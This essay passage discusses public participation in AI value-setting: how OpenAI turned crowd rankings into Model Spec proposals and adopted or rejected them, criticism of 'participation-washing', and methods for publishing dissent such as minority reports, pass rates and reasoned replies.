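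However, a lonely person talking to a model late at night may not want to hear about a disagreement over values. A model that keeps its position when challenged also needs a standard for what counts as a good reason to change it, and the people who set that standard could build the majority's view back in. Vishwarupe and colleagues raise this second problem. They also say that visible disagreement is only a precondition for pluralism and doesn't replace counting people's preferences.

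### How OpenAI handled the public's proposals

Participants can lose to the sponsor as well as to one another. In its 2025 study of how people ranked chatbot replies, OpenAI looked for places where the rankings departed from its Model Spec and turned them into proposed changes. It did this in two ways:

- A researcher read the responses and proposed a change. A model then judged whether participants' written reasons supported it, contradicted it or had no bearing on it.
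- A model searched for patterns of disagreement, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the Model Spec closer to the crowd's rankings.

In an internal review, staff then weighed the proposals against product changes already under way, the company's safety policy, and risks that participants couldn't have seen in the examples. Proposals to change rules with more authority were less likely to succeed.

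The company adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". Two secondary accounts agree on the details. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, one adopted change made clear that the model may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. The old wording already allowed "general persuasive political content", so this was more a clarification than a change of principle.

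OpenAI declined to act on two other preferences:

- Many participants wanted the model to tailor political content more closely to particular audiences. The company refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals.
- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. The company said this matched its own intentions but needed more research and product work first.

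LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same two decisions and adds that participants may not fully weigh safety during a brief ranking exercise.

These reasons are sensible, since someone comparing four replies to one request can't see what millions of tailored messages would do to an election. But OpenAI designed the exercise and could have described the risk to participants and asked them again. It concedes that finding out what people really wanted would mean going back to ask them about each proposed change and its effects, but it did not check the final proposals with participants.

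The study also concentrated on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI calls disagreement within the crowd important but leaves it to future research. The view of a participant in Agnes's position might therefore be too uncommon to become a proposal, or it might become one and then be rejected at internal review.

In October 2025, less than two months after the study came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for verified adults. Fortune (2025) noted that rivals such as xAI already offered sexually explicit companions. Participants who had opposed the change could not tell whether OpenAI had based its decision on other participants' views, competition or its own earlier plans.

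Altman responded to critics by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That is a reasonable argument for leaving adults alone, but Farah could accept it and still ask who elected the company to decide on tailored political messages.

### The charge of participation-washing

Critics use the term *participation-washing* for a process that asks the public and lets the sponsor decide. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes it as participation that benefits designers at participants' expense and manufactures consent for decisions made undemocratically. *Power to the People?* (Birhane et al., 2022) describes a French poster from May 1968 that makes a similar complaint. It conjugates the verb "to participate" through I, you, he, we and you, and ends with "they profit".

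*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2020) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who rank replies for a company improve its product, and the company should recognise this as work. Consultation has to fit a specific context, and participation as justice has to be genuine and long-term. A company that pays for an afternoon of rankings and then talks about empowering the public confuses these kinds of participation.

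Some evidence suggests that participation in AI is usually shallow. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects. Three of them involved people throughout the design, and ten involved people in setting the system's scope and purpose.

The most direct evidence about companies comes from *Going public* (Groves and colleagues, 2023), which is based on interviews with people working in commercial AI labs. One interviewee recalled a project whose staff were told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described a company reassuring itself that it had talked to "some Black people" and "they said it's fine". These accounts show that such things happen, but the sample was small and many interviewees already had an interest in public participation, so the study can't show how often.

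Sponsors and their staff have several replies. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed felt obliged to consult those their technology affects. Others thought consultation improved products and raised profits. OpenAI says that public feedback helps "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, and that publishing the Model Spec gives people something definite to criticise. It also presents the 2025 study as an early experiment, lists its weaknesses and has released the data, which a company interested only in appearances would have little reason to do.

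Sponsors can also point to changes, even if they are small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that companies have explored democratic alignment without meaningfully adopting it. However, Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution in 2024 and credited its public input project, which had collected answers from a thousand people.

The charge is hard to settle case by case because outsiders rarely know what the company would have done anyway. The company could help by publishing a list of the decisions that public input could change before the process starts, and reporting afterwards which of them did change. If no decisions are open to change, the exercise is market research, which is fine as long as the company calls it that.

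The choice of method is a less reliable guide. Groves and colleagues ranked the methods their interviewees mentioned by citizen power, with citizens' juries near the top and surveys at the bottom. But the Brussels jurors had no say over whether the city should use AI at all, and a survey would give respondents real power if its result bound the company.

### Ways of reporting dissent

A sponsor that keeps the final decision can still report honestly who disagreed. Three common methods suit different people.

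| Method | What readers find out | Whom it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority report | What dissenters thought and why | Agnes and Emil | Somebody has to decide which views get one |
| Pass, refusal and response rates | How many people gave no answer that the result could use | Boris, Clara and Farah | The numbers come without reasons |
| Reasoned reply from the sponsor | Why the sponsor didn't act on an objection | Dora | The sponsor judges its own case |

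A minority report, like the one in the French convention's final report, is useful even if it changes nothing at the time. One of Gabriel's conditions is that a process should be able to cope with the possibility that most people are morally wrong. In 1896, for example, Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only dissenter when the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, and in 1954 the court unanimously ruled against segregation in public schools. Later lawyers could use Harlan's reasons because the court had published them.

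In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, people trusted decisions more after seeing a chart that showed others disagreed about them. The chart had other features too, so the visible disagreement may not have been what raised trust, but it evidently didn't ruin it. Some institutions think that publishing dissent weakens a decision. The European Union's Court of Justice, for example, issues a single judgment without dissenting opinions.

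Dissenters should write the report of their dissent themselves, or at least approve it, since a language model's summary may miss what was unusual about their view. An organiser could offer a page to any group of dissenters that makes up, say, 5% of participants, and publish the remaining objections in a list.

Publishing rates is the easiest method. If the reported percentages cover only people who chose an option, readers also need to know how many passed or refused to choose. The response rate should appear beside these numbers, because Farah is not counted anywhere else. A sponsor may treat a high pass rate as permission to do as it likes, which is one reason to ask people why they passed.

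If a language model combined the answers, the organiser should publish how it did so. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes logging the model's instructions, version, input and output, so that affected groups can check whether minority concerns are still in the output. A participant who distrusts the result could then run the same instructions again, or change a sentence in them and see whether her view reappears.

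Requirements to give reasoned replies work best when someone can enforce them. A US federal agency that makes a rule after public comment has to respond to the significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency doesn't. The engineers who write the internet's technical standards follow a similar norm. They can reject an objection and adopt the standard anyway, but only after they have addressed the objection.

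No court will strike down a chatbot's constitution because the company ignored Dora, but the company could ask an independent panel to judge whether its replies deal with the objections, and agree to publish the panel's opinion. The company should also reply before it trains the model, because once it has paid for the training it has a strong reason to find every objection unconvincing.
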